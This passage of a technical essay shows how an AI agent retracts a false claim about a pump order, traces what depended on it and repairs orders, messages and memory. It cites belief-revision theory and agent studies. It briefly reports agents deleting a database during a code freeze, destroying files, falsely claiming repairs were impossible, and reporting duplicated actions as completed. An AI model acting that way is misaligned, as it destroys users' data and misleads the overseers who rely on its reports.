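The figures include only the user's losses. Suppose a needless cancellation would also leave the customer paying $2,000 for an idle crane. If the agent counts that loss too, it should cancel in the case with the late reply only when p is above about 70%, instead of 40%. Standing by a wrong claim can also hurt the customer, so concern for third parties doesn't always favour the same option.

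The calculation also leaves out the risk that users will stop reading flags if they see too many. A rule that allows a flag at 0.9% could produce many of them. If each flag did another $250 of harm by making the user less likely to read the next, the agent should flag a claim only if p was above about 5%. Nobody has measured that harm for pump buyers, and it probably varies a lot between users.

The agent may not have the authority to cancel, even when cancelling would be cheapest. In that case, it can put the deadline at the top of its message and try to reach someone who has that authority.

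### Pausing while the question is open

After flagging a claim, an agent can pause further actions that depend on it until the user replies, while leaving the existing order in place. This usually requires less authority than cancelling the order, and it stops the possible loss from growing.

Pausing has a cost too if P turns out to fit. Let w be the value of the work that would go to waste if the claim is wrong, and d the cost of delaying that work if the claim is right. Pausing is worthwhile when:

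pw > (1 − p)d

Suppose an hour of installation planning would waste $100 if P doesn't fit, and delaying it would cost $20 if P does. The agent should pause the planning only if p, the probability that P doesn't fit, is above about 17%. Suppose also that drilling into the user's pipe would do $2,000 of damage if P doesn't fit, and delaying it would cost $50 if P does. The agent should then hold off on drilling if p is above about 2.4%. If p is 9%, the agent can continue planning but should wait to drill.

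The first agent can easily pause its own work, but the second agent is also planning around P and will carry on unless the first knows that the second read "P fits" and tells it to wait.

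## Finding everything that rested on the claim

Suppose the manufacturer confirms that D1 is out of date. "P fits" had no other support, so the agent withdraws it. It then has to find every belief, plan, message and action that depended on D1, because any it misses will remain in effect. It also has to keep the conclusions that have other support. Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1970s, for programs that drew long chains of conclusions from assumptions that might be wrong.

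### Beliefs stored with their reasons

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) works alongside another program, the problem solver. Whenever the problem solver draws a conclusion, it sends Doyle's system the conclusion and the beliefs it used. Doyle's system stores these reports, called *justifications*, and works out which conclusions currently have support. De Kleer (1986) describes this design in *An Assumption-based TMS* before proposing his own.

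A belief is *in* if it has at least one valid justification and *out* if it has none. A belief that is out may still be true, so marking "P fits" as out retracts it without denying it.

When a belief loses its last justification, the system updates the rest in roughly this way:

1. It marks the belief out and sets aside every belief whose support ran through it, directly or through other beliefs.
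2. It restores any of these that has a justification made up entirely of beliefs that are still in.
3. It repeats step 2, since each restored belief may support others.
4. When it can restore nothing more, it marks the remainder out.

Setting all the dependents aside first prevents beliefs from surviving only because they support each other. Suppose the first agent cited the second agent's memory entry, "P is compatible", as further support for "P fits", although the entry itself came from "P fits". If the system checked one belief at a time, each would still be justified by the other, and both would survive the loss of D1. If it set both aside first, it would restore neither, because neither has support that doesn't depend on the other.

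A justification can also require some other belief to be out. The agent could record that "P fits" holds if D1 is in and "a newer datasheet contradicts D1" is out. If the agent then found such a datasheet, the system would mark "P fits" out. If the newer sheet turned out to describe a different pump, the system could restore "P fits" and its dependents without deriving them again. But it can restore only what the problem solver had already worked out. If the doubt stopped the agent halfway through the installation plan, the other half would still be missing, and de Kleer describes how hard it is to fill such gaps without repeating work.

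### The pump order as a graph

Suppose the agent also has D3, an independent test sheet showing that P works with the user's controller. D1 says the same, so that claim has two separate justifications, while "P fits" has only D1. The agent can draw these links as a graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever depends on it. Withdrawing D1 has the following effects:

| Item | What it rests on | After D1 goes |
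|---|---|---|
| P fits | D1 | Falls |
| P works with the controller | D1, or D3 on its own | Survives on D3 |
| P is the right pump to buy | P fits, and P works with the controller | Falls |
| An order for 40 units of P exists | The supplier's system | Survives, but somebody must decide whether to keep it |
| Forty usable pumps will arrive on Friday | The order, and P fits | Falls |
| The customer has an email promising Friday | The sent email | Survives, but the agent must check whether the date still holds |
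| Pipework steps in the installation plan | P fits | Fall, until somebody checks them |
| Wiring steps in the installation plan | P works with the controller | Survive |

The order and the email each take up two rows because an action can still be right when the reason for it turns out to be wrong. The agent also needs to split up the installation plan so that it doesn't discard wiring steps that are still sound.

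The result depends on how much detail the agent recorded about its sources. If the newer datasheet corrects only the flange drawing, D1 may still be good evidence about the controller, and the agent should withdraw one line of D1 instead of the whole document. The agent can also withdraw too little, by counting D3 as independent when the test laboratory copied its controller data from D1. The graph then needs an arrow from D1 to D3, and withdrawing D1 also removes the support for the controller claim.

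### Working with two datasheets at once

At step 31 the agent doesn't yet know which datasheet is right. Doyle's system keeps a single consistent set of beliefs, so the agent would have to choose between D1 and the newer sheet, D2, and revise every belief that depended on that choice if it was wrong. De Kleer wanted to compare alternatives side by side, partly because he was building programs to find faults in electronic circuits, where any of several components might be the broken one.

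His system labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. If the assumptions are that each document is correct, the labels are:

- P fits: {D1}
- P does not fit: {D2}
- P works with the controller: {D1} or {D3}
- P is the right pump to buy: {D1}

To find the last label, the system combines the label for the fit with each label for the controller, which gives {D1} and {D1, D3}. It drops the larger set because D1 alone is enough. It also records {D1, D2} as a contradictory combination, which de Kleer calls a *nogood*, and ignores any conclusion that needs both.

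The agent checks which labels fit inside {D2, D3} to find out what follows if D2 and D3 are correct. The controller claim's label fits because the claim needs only D3. The claim therefore holds whichever datasheet is right about the flange, so the second agent can continue with the wiring while the user looks into the fit. This check suits a claim that the agent has only flagged.

The drawback is the number of combinations. Twenty doubtful assumptions allow more than a million. The system doesn't list them all, but de Kleer says his approach suits tasks that call for every solution and does extra work when one is enough. For an agent with three doubtful documents, there are only eight combinations, so the extra work should be small.

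### Giving up as little as possible

Logicians have studied the same problem without assuming that anyone stored the reasons. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, developed the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. It distinguishes three kinds of change. *Expansion* adds a belief and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes a belief without adding its opposite, as in retracting. *Revision* adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. If K is everything the agent believes, the usual definition builds a revision from the other two operations:

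K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

To adopt "P does not fit", the agent first contracts its beliefs by "P fits" and then adds the new claim.

The guiding idea is minimal change, which means giving up as few beliefs as possible. Suppose the agent believes "D1 is current" and "if D1 is current, P fits". Together these imply that P fits, so if the agent gives up that conclusion, it can keep either belief but not both. The AGM method, *partial meet contraction*, finds all the largest sets of the agent's beliefs that don't imply the unwanted claim, selects the best of them, and keeps only what the selected sets have in common. An agent with no preference between the two beliefs would lose both. If it trusted its reading of the flange more than the date on the sheet, it would keep the conditional and give up "D1 is current".

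The theory leaves that preference open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry, so that we would normally give up a single observation before a law of nature.

The most disputed part of AGM is the *recovery* postulate. It requires that if someone gives up a belief and then adds it back, they regain everything they believed before:

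K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to the recovery postulate. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. The postulate then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel is the only source for that.

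This happens because AGM counts every logical consequence of a belief as a belief. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son also believes, by this standard, that "if she had a child, she had a son". Giving up the belief that she had a child doesn't require giving up this conditional, so it stays, and the belief that she had a son returns as soon as the belief that she had a child does. A truth maintenance system would have removed the conditional along with the novel, its only source. Recovery also fails in versions of the theory that use a *belief base*, a list of beliefs that leaves out their logical consequences.

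An agent's memory is much closer to a belief base, and recovery would be a poor rule for it. If the agent discards D1 and a fitter then reports that at least one of P's connections matches, the agent shouldn't go back to believing everything in D1 about the others. To avoid this, it needs to know which beliefs came only from D1, and the AGM postulates don't track sources.

### When a claim loses one of its two supports

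Most language-model agents have no truth maintenance system and must work out the consequences of a withdrawal by reading. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten open-weight models could do this. In the simplest task, a model had to choose from three candidates the one with priority or, if none had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the statement that one candidate had priority and asked again. In half the cases, that candidate also had the highest score, so it was still the right choice.

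Every model answered correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They often dropped the conclusion along with the reason. In some replies, the model seemed to have left the candidate who lost priority out of the comparison.

The researchers adapted three existing sets of problems in the same way. One, bAbI, asks where a person is after a series of movements, and the other two test logical inference. A typical ProofWriter problem states that Anne is blue and kind, that blue people are quiet, and that kind people are quiet. If the researchers withdraw "Anne is blue", she is still quiet because she is kind, just as the controller claim survives on D3. The table gives average accuracy, with and without a short written explanation before the second answer:

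| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Should stay, with reasoning | Answer should change | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

Written reasoning helped on every task, particularly when the answer should stay the same. Scores on the two logic tasks were low partly because the problems were hard, and the models often got them wrong even before the withdrawal. On bAbI, models without written reasoning did worse when the answer should change than when it should stay, so models don't always change their answers too readily.

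Park and colleagues found that telling models to reconsider did little. They tried instructions such as one to exclude the withdrawn evidence and keep the previous answer if it still had support. In cases where the answer should stay, instructions that pointed to the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across five models and the four tasks, while general advice to be careful raised it by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on a task raised accuracy in these cases by 32 to 53 points on that task, but training on the candidate task raised it by only 2 to 6 points on the other three.

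The ten models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Today's leading models are more capable and usually reason before answering, so they would probably keep more of the right answers. But larger models did not always do better. In the candidate task, Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer in 91% of the cases where it should have, while the larger Qwen3 14B did so in only 17%. If the pump agent has a graph, its harness can avoid relying on this ability by listing what still supports a claim. "D1 is withdrawn; D3 still supports the controller claim" gives the model more information than "think again".

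### Changes that nobody connects to the old claim

In that experiment, it was clear which statement had been withdrawn. Often, though, nobody withdraws a statement, and a later event makes it false. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such scenarios from conversations between users and assistants. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a cycle route for the coming week. The researchers call this a *propagated* conflict because a change in one fact invalidates another. In the simpler scenarios, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

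The team asked three questions about each scenario, in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine general models, with these scores:

| Type of question | Same fact | Propagated conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Asks for help that depends on the current facts | 71% | 55% |

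Its overall score was 55.2%, and the next best general model scored 31.3%. Newer models may do better, but the differences between the questions are informative. A model could correctly answer a direct question about whether the old fact still held, then go along with a request that assumed it did. The pump agent may likewise recommend gaskets if the user writes "Since P fits, which gaskets should I buy?", even though it would have correctly answered whether P fits.

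Storing the new information was not enough either. When LightMem, a memory product, saved new evidence, it retrieved three existing entries for comparison. These included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, and the old one usually came first when a question mentioned the old fact.

Chao and colleagues then built a prototype, CUPMem, that looks for outdated memories whenever new information arrives. It also searches related areas of the user's life, so if the user breaks a leg, it checks memories about how they travel. It then keeps each old memory, marks it stale, replaces it, or records that the current fact is unknown. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it gave suitable practical help in only 32% of the same-fact scenarios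 and 43% of the propagated ones, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its list of related areas is designed for everyday life, so a purchasing agent would need a different one.

Some of the benchmark's conflicts are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The benchmark counts this as evidence that they no longer live in Portland, but they might be on holiday. It would be wiser for an assistant to ask than to silently change the address, and the pump agent should be similarly careful about dropping claims on indirect evidence.

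### Tracking what a research agent has concluded

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of stored justifications to agents that search the web and write reports. Its system keeps a graph with separate node types for sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, accepted conclusions, plan steps and pieces of draft text. Links between nodes mark relations such as support, contradiction and dependence. When an item loses its support, the system keeps it, labels it *contested*, *stale* or *retracted*, and records the change in a permanent log.

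DeepRewind also tries to stop an agent from accepting a conclusion too early. Before the agent accepts one, a language model predicts how the graph would change, and the system scores how hard the step would be to reverse. With the weights used in the experiments, the score is:

IRR = (κ + λ + γ) / 3

All three quantities run from 0 to 1. κ measures how far accepting the conclusion would narrow the competing hypotheses, λ is the share of the evidence that contradicts the conclusion, weighted by reliability, and γ is the cost of withdrawing or redoing whatever would depend on it. The system also estimates TC, the chance that later research would expose a mistake, and lets the agent accept the conclusion only if:

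IRR × (1 − TC) ≤ 0.35

It always blocks a contested claim, one with substantial evidence on both sides and no clear winner.

In the pump example, suppose (with invented numbers) that accepting "P fits" would raise the agent's confidence from 50% to 90%, so κ is about 0.53. A quarter of the evidence points the other way, so λ is 0.25. Five later items would depend on the claim, so γ is 0.75 under the published settings. IRR is then about 0.51. If later steps have only a 20% chance of revealing a bad fit, the result is 0.41 and the system blocks the claim. If a fitter is due to measure the pipe and TC rises to 50%, the result is about 0.26 and the agent can go ahead.

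The formula suits reports better than purchases. γ counts items, so a $4,800 order has the same weight as a paragraph in a draft. γ also reaches its maximum at seven dependents, so the score doesn't distinguish seven from seventy.

If reliable evidence later counts against an accepted conclusion, the system retracts the conclusion and any justification that served only that conclusion. It marks plans and drafts that depended on the conclusion as stale, and keeps findings that have independent support. In the pump case, it would retract "P fits", mark the pipework steps as stale and keep the controller claim. The rollback follows fixed rules and needs no further calls to a language model.

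Abaskohi and colleagues added DeepRewind to an existing research agent and tested it with four models on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. Recall, the share of the benchmarks' expected findings that appeared in the agent's reports, rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The agent also made fewer premature commitments, meaning accepted conclusions that later evidence in the same run overturned. Averaged over three ways of choosing the agent's starting belief, these fell by 59.1%, from about 34% of accepted conclusions to 14%. That comparison used only GPT-4o, an older model.

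Most of DeepRewind's benefit came from blocking conclusions early. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's recall was 16.2% without it, 17.8% with only rollback, 19.0% with only blocking, and 19.6% with both. An agent that waits for better evidence before it relies on "P fits" has less to trace afterwards.

The researchers did not check the predicted graph changes or the reversibility scores against correct values, because the benchmarks don't supply any. The measure of premature commitments also depends on thresholds they chose for the reliability and strength of contrary evidence. The better recall shows that the system as a whole helped, but the individual scores could still be inaccurate. In some of the failed runs they examined, rollback left a stale item in place because the graph lacked a link or had the wrong type of link.

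### Links that are missing from the text

Missing links were less of a problem for Doyle's system, because its problem solver applied explicit rules and could report exactly which beliefs each rule had used. A language model that writes "use M12 bolts" has its whole context as input, and nothing in the process lists which sentences affected that output. The agent can state its reasons, but it may leave some out. A truth maintenance system would not detect the omission, because it treats each belief as a bare symbol and can't check whether D1 supports "P fits".

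A statement can also depend on a claim without mentioning it. "Use M12 bolts" depends on P's flange but mentions neither P nor D1, so a search for either would miss it. Some dependents are never written down. After reading "P fits", the agent stopped comparing other pumps and the user may have decided not to measure the pipe, but neither has an entry that someone could mark stale.

An agent that records too few links will miss work that depended on a withdrawn claim. It could avoid this by treating everything in its context as support for whatever it writes next, but withdrawing D1 would then cast doubt on all its later work, including the wiring steps and the spelling of the customer's name, and it would have to recheck nearly everything.

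As a compromise, the agent can start from two lists. The short list contains items found through the recorded links, which almost certainly need attention. The long list contains everything the agent did after it first read D1, and should include all other dependents, since nothing earlier can have relied on it. The agent can then search the long list for the pump's name, its part number and figures that came from D1, such as the 50 mm flange. For each remaining item, it can ask a model whether the item would have been different if P didn't fit. The STALE results suggest that the model will miss some dependents, so the agent should begin with orders, messages and memory entries, where a missed one could do the most harm.

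The search is easier if the agent records its reasons whenever an action affects something outside its own workspace. For the order, it could write one line, "40 units of P, because P fits (D1, flange drawing) and works with the controller (D1, D3)". If the agent keeps that line in a file, it will survive compaction. The graph still can't include what other people did with the claim. The agent can't see that the customer hired a crane after reading the email, but it can record who received the delivery date and when.

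## Repairing the world and the agent's own record

After the agent withdraws "P fits" and finds what depended on it, forty pumps are still on order, the customer still has an email that promises Friday, and the second agent's plan still contains pipework steps for P. Each needs a separate repair, and the agent must also decide how to describe the mistake in its own record.

### What the agent can still undo

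*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the outside world. Software can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the later text, but how fully it can restore the world depends on what the agent did. In the paper's terms, an action is *reversible* if a second action exactly cancels it, *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but another action can leave the world in an acceptable state, and *irreversible* if no compensation exists or it would take too many resources.

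Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. The pump agent's three actions compare as follows:

| What the agent did | Kind of action | What it can do now |
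|---|---|---|
| Saved "P fits" to memory | Reversible until another agent uses the entry | Mark the entry as withdrawn and correct any plan based on it |
| Ordered 40 units of P | Compensable | Cancel the order or return the pumps, perhaps for a fee |
| Emailed the customer a delivery date | Irreversible | Write again, which may limit the loss |

The agent can't cancel the order without the supplier's agreement, and it can't take back the email because the customer has read it. Restoring the memory file would leave the second agent's faulty plan in place.

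Restoring a file can also erase somebody else's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that another person had edited after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's change and the other person's. A three-way merge, which takes the later edits into account, kept those edits when they were in a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. If a fitter added a pipe measurement to the pump agent's memory file at noon, restoring the morning's copy would delete it.

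### When an agent wrongly rules out a repair

An agent can be wrong about whether an action is reversible. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's posts about what happened next. The agent said that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that includes database changes, and NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive said users could restore a backup with one click.

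Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. If he had relied on the answer, he would have given up on data he could still recover. A false "this can't be undone" is especially harmful because people who believe it stop looking for a repair, so they may never learn it was false.

An agent can also be wrong about what there is to undo. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder but believed that it had succeeded. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in that folder. Vanlightly concludes that agents may be poor judges of their own repairs, because the false belief that caused the damage also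 misdirects the attempt to fix it. The pump agent should ask the supplier before it tells its user that the order is final.

### Pairing each step with a compensation

Database designers in the 1980s had to deal with long jobs that stopped halfway. A database *transaction* normally takes effect completely or not at all, and the system usually locks the data it uses until it ends. If one transaction lasts for hours, others have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into shorter ones, T1 to Tn, and pairing them with *compensating transactions*, C1, C2 and so on. They called the whole sequence a *saga*. The system guarantees that either every step finishes:

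T1, T2, ..., Tn

or, if the saga stops after step j, the compensations run in reverse order:

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

A compensation reverses one transaction's effect while keeping the changes other transactions have made since. Suppose a flight has 100 bookings, T1 adds one, and another customer then books a seat, which makes 102. If the first customer's trip is cancelled, C1 has to subtract one and leave 101, because writing back the old figure of 100 would erase the other customer's booking. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz make the same point in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990). Because the other transactions' effects remain, the database may not end up as it would have been if the first transaction had never happened.

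Garcia-Molina and Salem admit that some steps, such as firing a missile, may have no compensation. But they think it may be possible to compensate for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. They would therefore count the pump agent's email as compensable, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete them. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as undoing, because a second email can stop the customer from hiring a crane, but the customer will still have read the first.

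Compensations can fail too. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative, or having a person correct the faulty step so that the saga can continue. If the supplier refuses to cancel, the agent could ask to return the pumps, and if that also fails, it should hand the problem to the user. According to Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, many developers can write and test a saga, but few get it right when the server crashes. They recommend software that keeps track of a workflow's progress, so that the compensations still run after a crash.

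A saga fits the pump case imperfectly. In strict reverse order, the agent would correct its memory, write to the customer and then cancel the order. If the supplier charges a $1,200 restocking fee from midnight, the agent should cancel first. A saga also starts compensating when the job can't continue, and it compensates for every step back to the start or to a saved point. All the pump agent's steps succeeded, but some were based on the false claim "P fits". The agent should therefore compensate only for the steps that its dependency graph links to that claim, and leave the wiring plan alone.

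### Requests that go out twice

A programmer writes a saga's compensations in advance, and the system stores the details each one will need. An agent chooses many of its steps as it goes, so it may have no compensation prepared for them. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts the method by saving each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, then using them to work out what to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs, and the model may invent either. If it invents an order number, for example, it could cancel someone else's order for pumps.

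Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can cause it to repeat an action. Services often recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that restored agents wrote slightly different requests, which services treated as new. All ten restored runs duplicated an action, compared with none of the ten runs without a restore. Few researchers have worked on such problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

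Duplicates can happen without a restore. If the agent sends an order and the connection times out, the supplier may or may not have received it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs with faults of this kind. Leading models that were told to do everything exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when a check could show whether the request had worked. They did so in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice.

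Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose the agent looks at the supplier's list of orders and finds nothing. Its order may be lost or still on its way, and the agent can't tell which from what it has seen so far. An agent that always completes the job must eventually resend a lost order, so it will also resend one that is merely late enough, and the supplier will receive two. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest time a request can take.

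The remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result without repeating the action. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or had changed the key when it retried. A restored agent could easily change the key, so it seems safer for the harness to create it and store it outside the agent's context.

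Agents rarely reported the duplicates. In 90% of the runs where they duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed. Li counts an action as duplicated even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer refunded for a second charge has still paid twice in the meantime.

### Restoring the files along with the context

An agent that works only on files has fewer of these problems, because its harness can restore the files. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the harness saves the agent's context and workspace files at every decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a *rewind memory*, a summary of what it learned from the failed attempt. The harness then restores the context and files together and adds the memory. It takes earlier tool results from a log instead of running the tools again, so it doesn't repeat requests from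 before the checkpoint. Rewinding doesn't undo requests the agent sent to outside services after the checkpoint.

The team tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. After every submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had not met. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the share of completed assignments from 62.2% to 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the share rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, while agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts completed 70.8%.

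In one assignment, an agent had to repair a software library and list image files, six of them deliberately damaged, without changing the damaged ones. It ran the listing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. Without AgentRewind, the agent later created damaged replacements, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point just before it ran the program, kept its finished repairs and met all ten requirements.

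Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time:

| What the system restored or kept | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Context, files and rewind memory | 87.8% |
| Context and rewind memory, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and rewind memory, but not context | 65.9% |
| Context and files, but no rewind memory | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context without the files was much worse than not rewinding at all. The agent's history went back to before its mistake, but the files kept the changes it had made. The pump agent would be in the same position if somebody restored its context to a point before the order, because the order would still be in the supplier's system.

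Unlike the pump agent, the agent in the tests also received an alert from an outside program when its work fell short, and it needed no outside service to fix the problem.

### What should survive a restore

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, examined which claims an agent should keep when it returns to an earlier state. In their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, the agent can ask to go back, but a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, decides whether it does. The reviewer also checks progress at intervals, in case the agent has not noticed a problem. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure, to save as much good work as possible.

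Four kinds of information survive the restore: the goal, reusable facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an explanation of the latest failure. Claims about the agent's current situation do not survive. If an agent in a simulated house takes a key from a drawer and then returns to a point before that, it should remember finding the key in the drawer but not believe that it is holding the key.

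Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), and questions that require web searches and other tools (GAIA). Its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best rival method's, depending on the model. With DeepSeek-V3, it averaged 69.4% and the best rival averaged 62.9%. The method came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it scored 50.7% and Reflexion, which keeps written lessons but doesn't restore anything, scored 52.6%.

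Restoring the state and keeping the lessons worked much better together than separately. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, an agent with neither completed 67.9% of tasks. Restoring alone raised this to 69.4% and keeping lessons alone to 70.5%, while doing both raised it to 76.8%. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a rewind function alone helped agents little and sometimes made them perform worse.

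The pump agent needs a different rule for claims about the current situation. Yu and colleagues can discard these claims because their system also restores the situation. If somebody returns the pump agent to a checkpoint from before the order, "forty units of P are on order" is still true, and it is the claim the agent most needs to keep. Without it, the agent might order another forty.

### Leaving the mistake in the history

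When an agent can't undo the effects of its error, a history that hides the error can mislead whoever reads it next. Pakhomov and colleagues, at Salesforce, measured this in the experiment described earlier, where a new model took over from an agent that had entered a wrong value. A truthful note raised the score from 51% to 66%, while a history rewritten to hide the error lowered it from 50% to 44%. The agents were filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right value for each square. Either gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 took over about two thirds of the way through a task and had up to 24 steps. The score was the share of right values in the next two or three unfinished squares, which usually included the square with the wrong value.

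The truthful note and the rewritten history both contained the right value, so the rewritten history should have helped if the new model had copied what it saw. One explanation is that a model uses the history as a list of what remains to be done, and doesn't return to a square that seems finished. A follow-up experiment gave this some support, because a false report that a square was finished did less harm to the remaining squares when it named a square the researchers had in fact repaired. But that experiment was incomplete, and the models may only have shifted their effort from one square to another.

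The benefit of the truthful note was fairly narrow, since about 12 of the 15 points it added came from the square it named. In the 47 cases where that square didn't count towards the score, the note helped gpt-5.5 and hurt claude-sonnet-5. In a separate set of runs, a note that gave only the right value raised the score by about 12 points, compared with 16 for the full note. An agent that knows P doesn't fit, but not which pump does, should expect less benefit from writing a truthful note.

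The second experiment independently varied a database change and the message about it, using 65 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday applications. A success message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was there. Completion rates were therefore similar in the two cases where the message was true (45% and 49%), which suggests that models can cope with a failed action if they know about it.

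In AppWorld, the advantage of a success message over a failure message was 27 points greater when the change was present than when it was missing. The effect was much weaker in a similar test on the grid task, where the difference was only about 4 points and the result was clear only for claude-sonnet-5. One of the eight models tested on AppWorld, gpt-4o-mini, showed no clear effect and repeated the request in more than half its runs, whichever message it received.

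The experiments also don't fully show why the edits had these effects. The truthful note appeared as a user's message, while the false entry appeared as the agent's own action. Chen and colleagues found that models challenge an error more readily when it seems to come from somebody else, so the source of the note may explain part of its advantage. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test a false note or a truthful rewrite, which would have separated the effect of the source from the effect of truthfulness. The wording also differed in AppWorld, where the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed and the success message was an ordinary confirmation.

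The 24-step limit may have affected the first result too. Models used all their steps in 80% of runs with the rewritten history, compared with 60% of runs with the truthful note. However, the gap in scores had already appeared after six steps. The researchers edited individual entries themselves rather than testing a working compaction system, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

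Still, this and the AgentRewind result together give the pump agent good reason to leave "P fits" in its memory and add a new entry: "'P fits' is withdrawn because D1 is out of date. 40 units of P are on order. Cancellation has been requested but not confirmed." Vanlightly recommends logs like this, where a correction is added without overwriting the old entry, just as a journal's correction notice leaves the original article in place.

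The agent should update the entry once it has checked the supplier's system and found the order cancelled. Otherwise, the next agent to read the entry may try to cancel the order again, and by then the customer's only order with the supplier may be the one for the replacement pumps.

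## Telling those who relied on the statement

The agent has now withdrawn "P fits", asked the supplier to cancel the order and noted both in its memory, but the people and agents who relied on the claim don't know this. The user may be about to pay an installer, the customer has a crane booked for Friday, and the second agent is still planning pipework. Courts, regulators and several professions have rules for such situations. The rules differ on whom a speaker must tell, how soon, and how serious the error must be before the duty applies.

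### Before the other side acts

In January 1934 a doctor named O'Flanagan, who was selling his practice, truthfully said it took in £2,000 a year, or about £38 a week. He then fell ill, and by May, when the buyer signed, the takings had dropped to £5 a week. Nobody told the buyer. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), the English Court of Appeal let him out of the contract. Lord Wright held that a statement made to persuade someone to enter a contract is a "continuing representation", which stays in effect until the other side acts on it. A speaker who learns in the meantime that it is no longer true has to say so.

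*Pre-Contractual Misrepresentation and the Limits of the Principle in With v. O'Flanagan* (Bigwood, 2005) separates this case from one where the speaker discovers that a statement was wrong all along. In that second case, the speaker has already misrepresented the facts, and staying silent after the discovery can make an innocent misrepresentation fraudulent. "P fits" belongs to the second case, because the flange was the wrong size from the start. The delivery date is closer to the doctor's takings, since Friday may have been realistic when the agent wrote the email.

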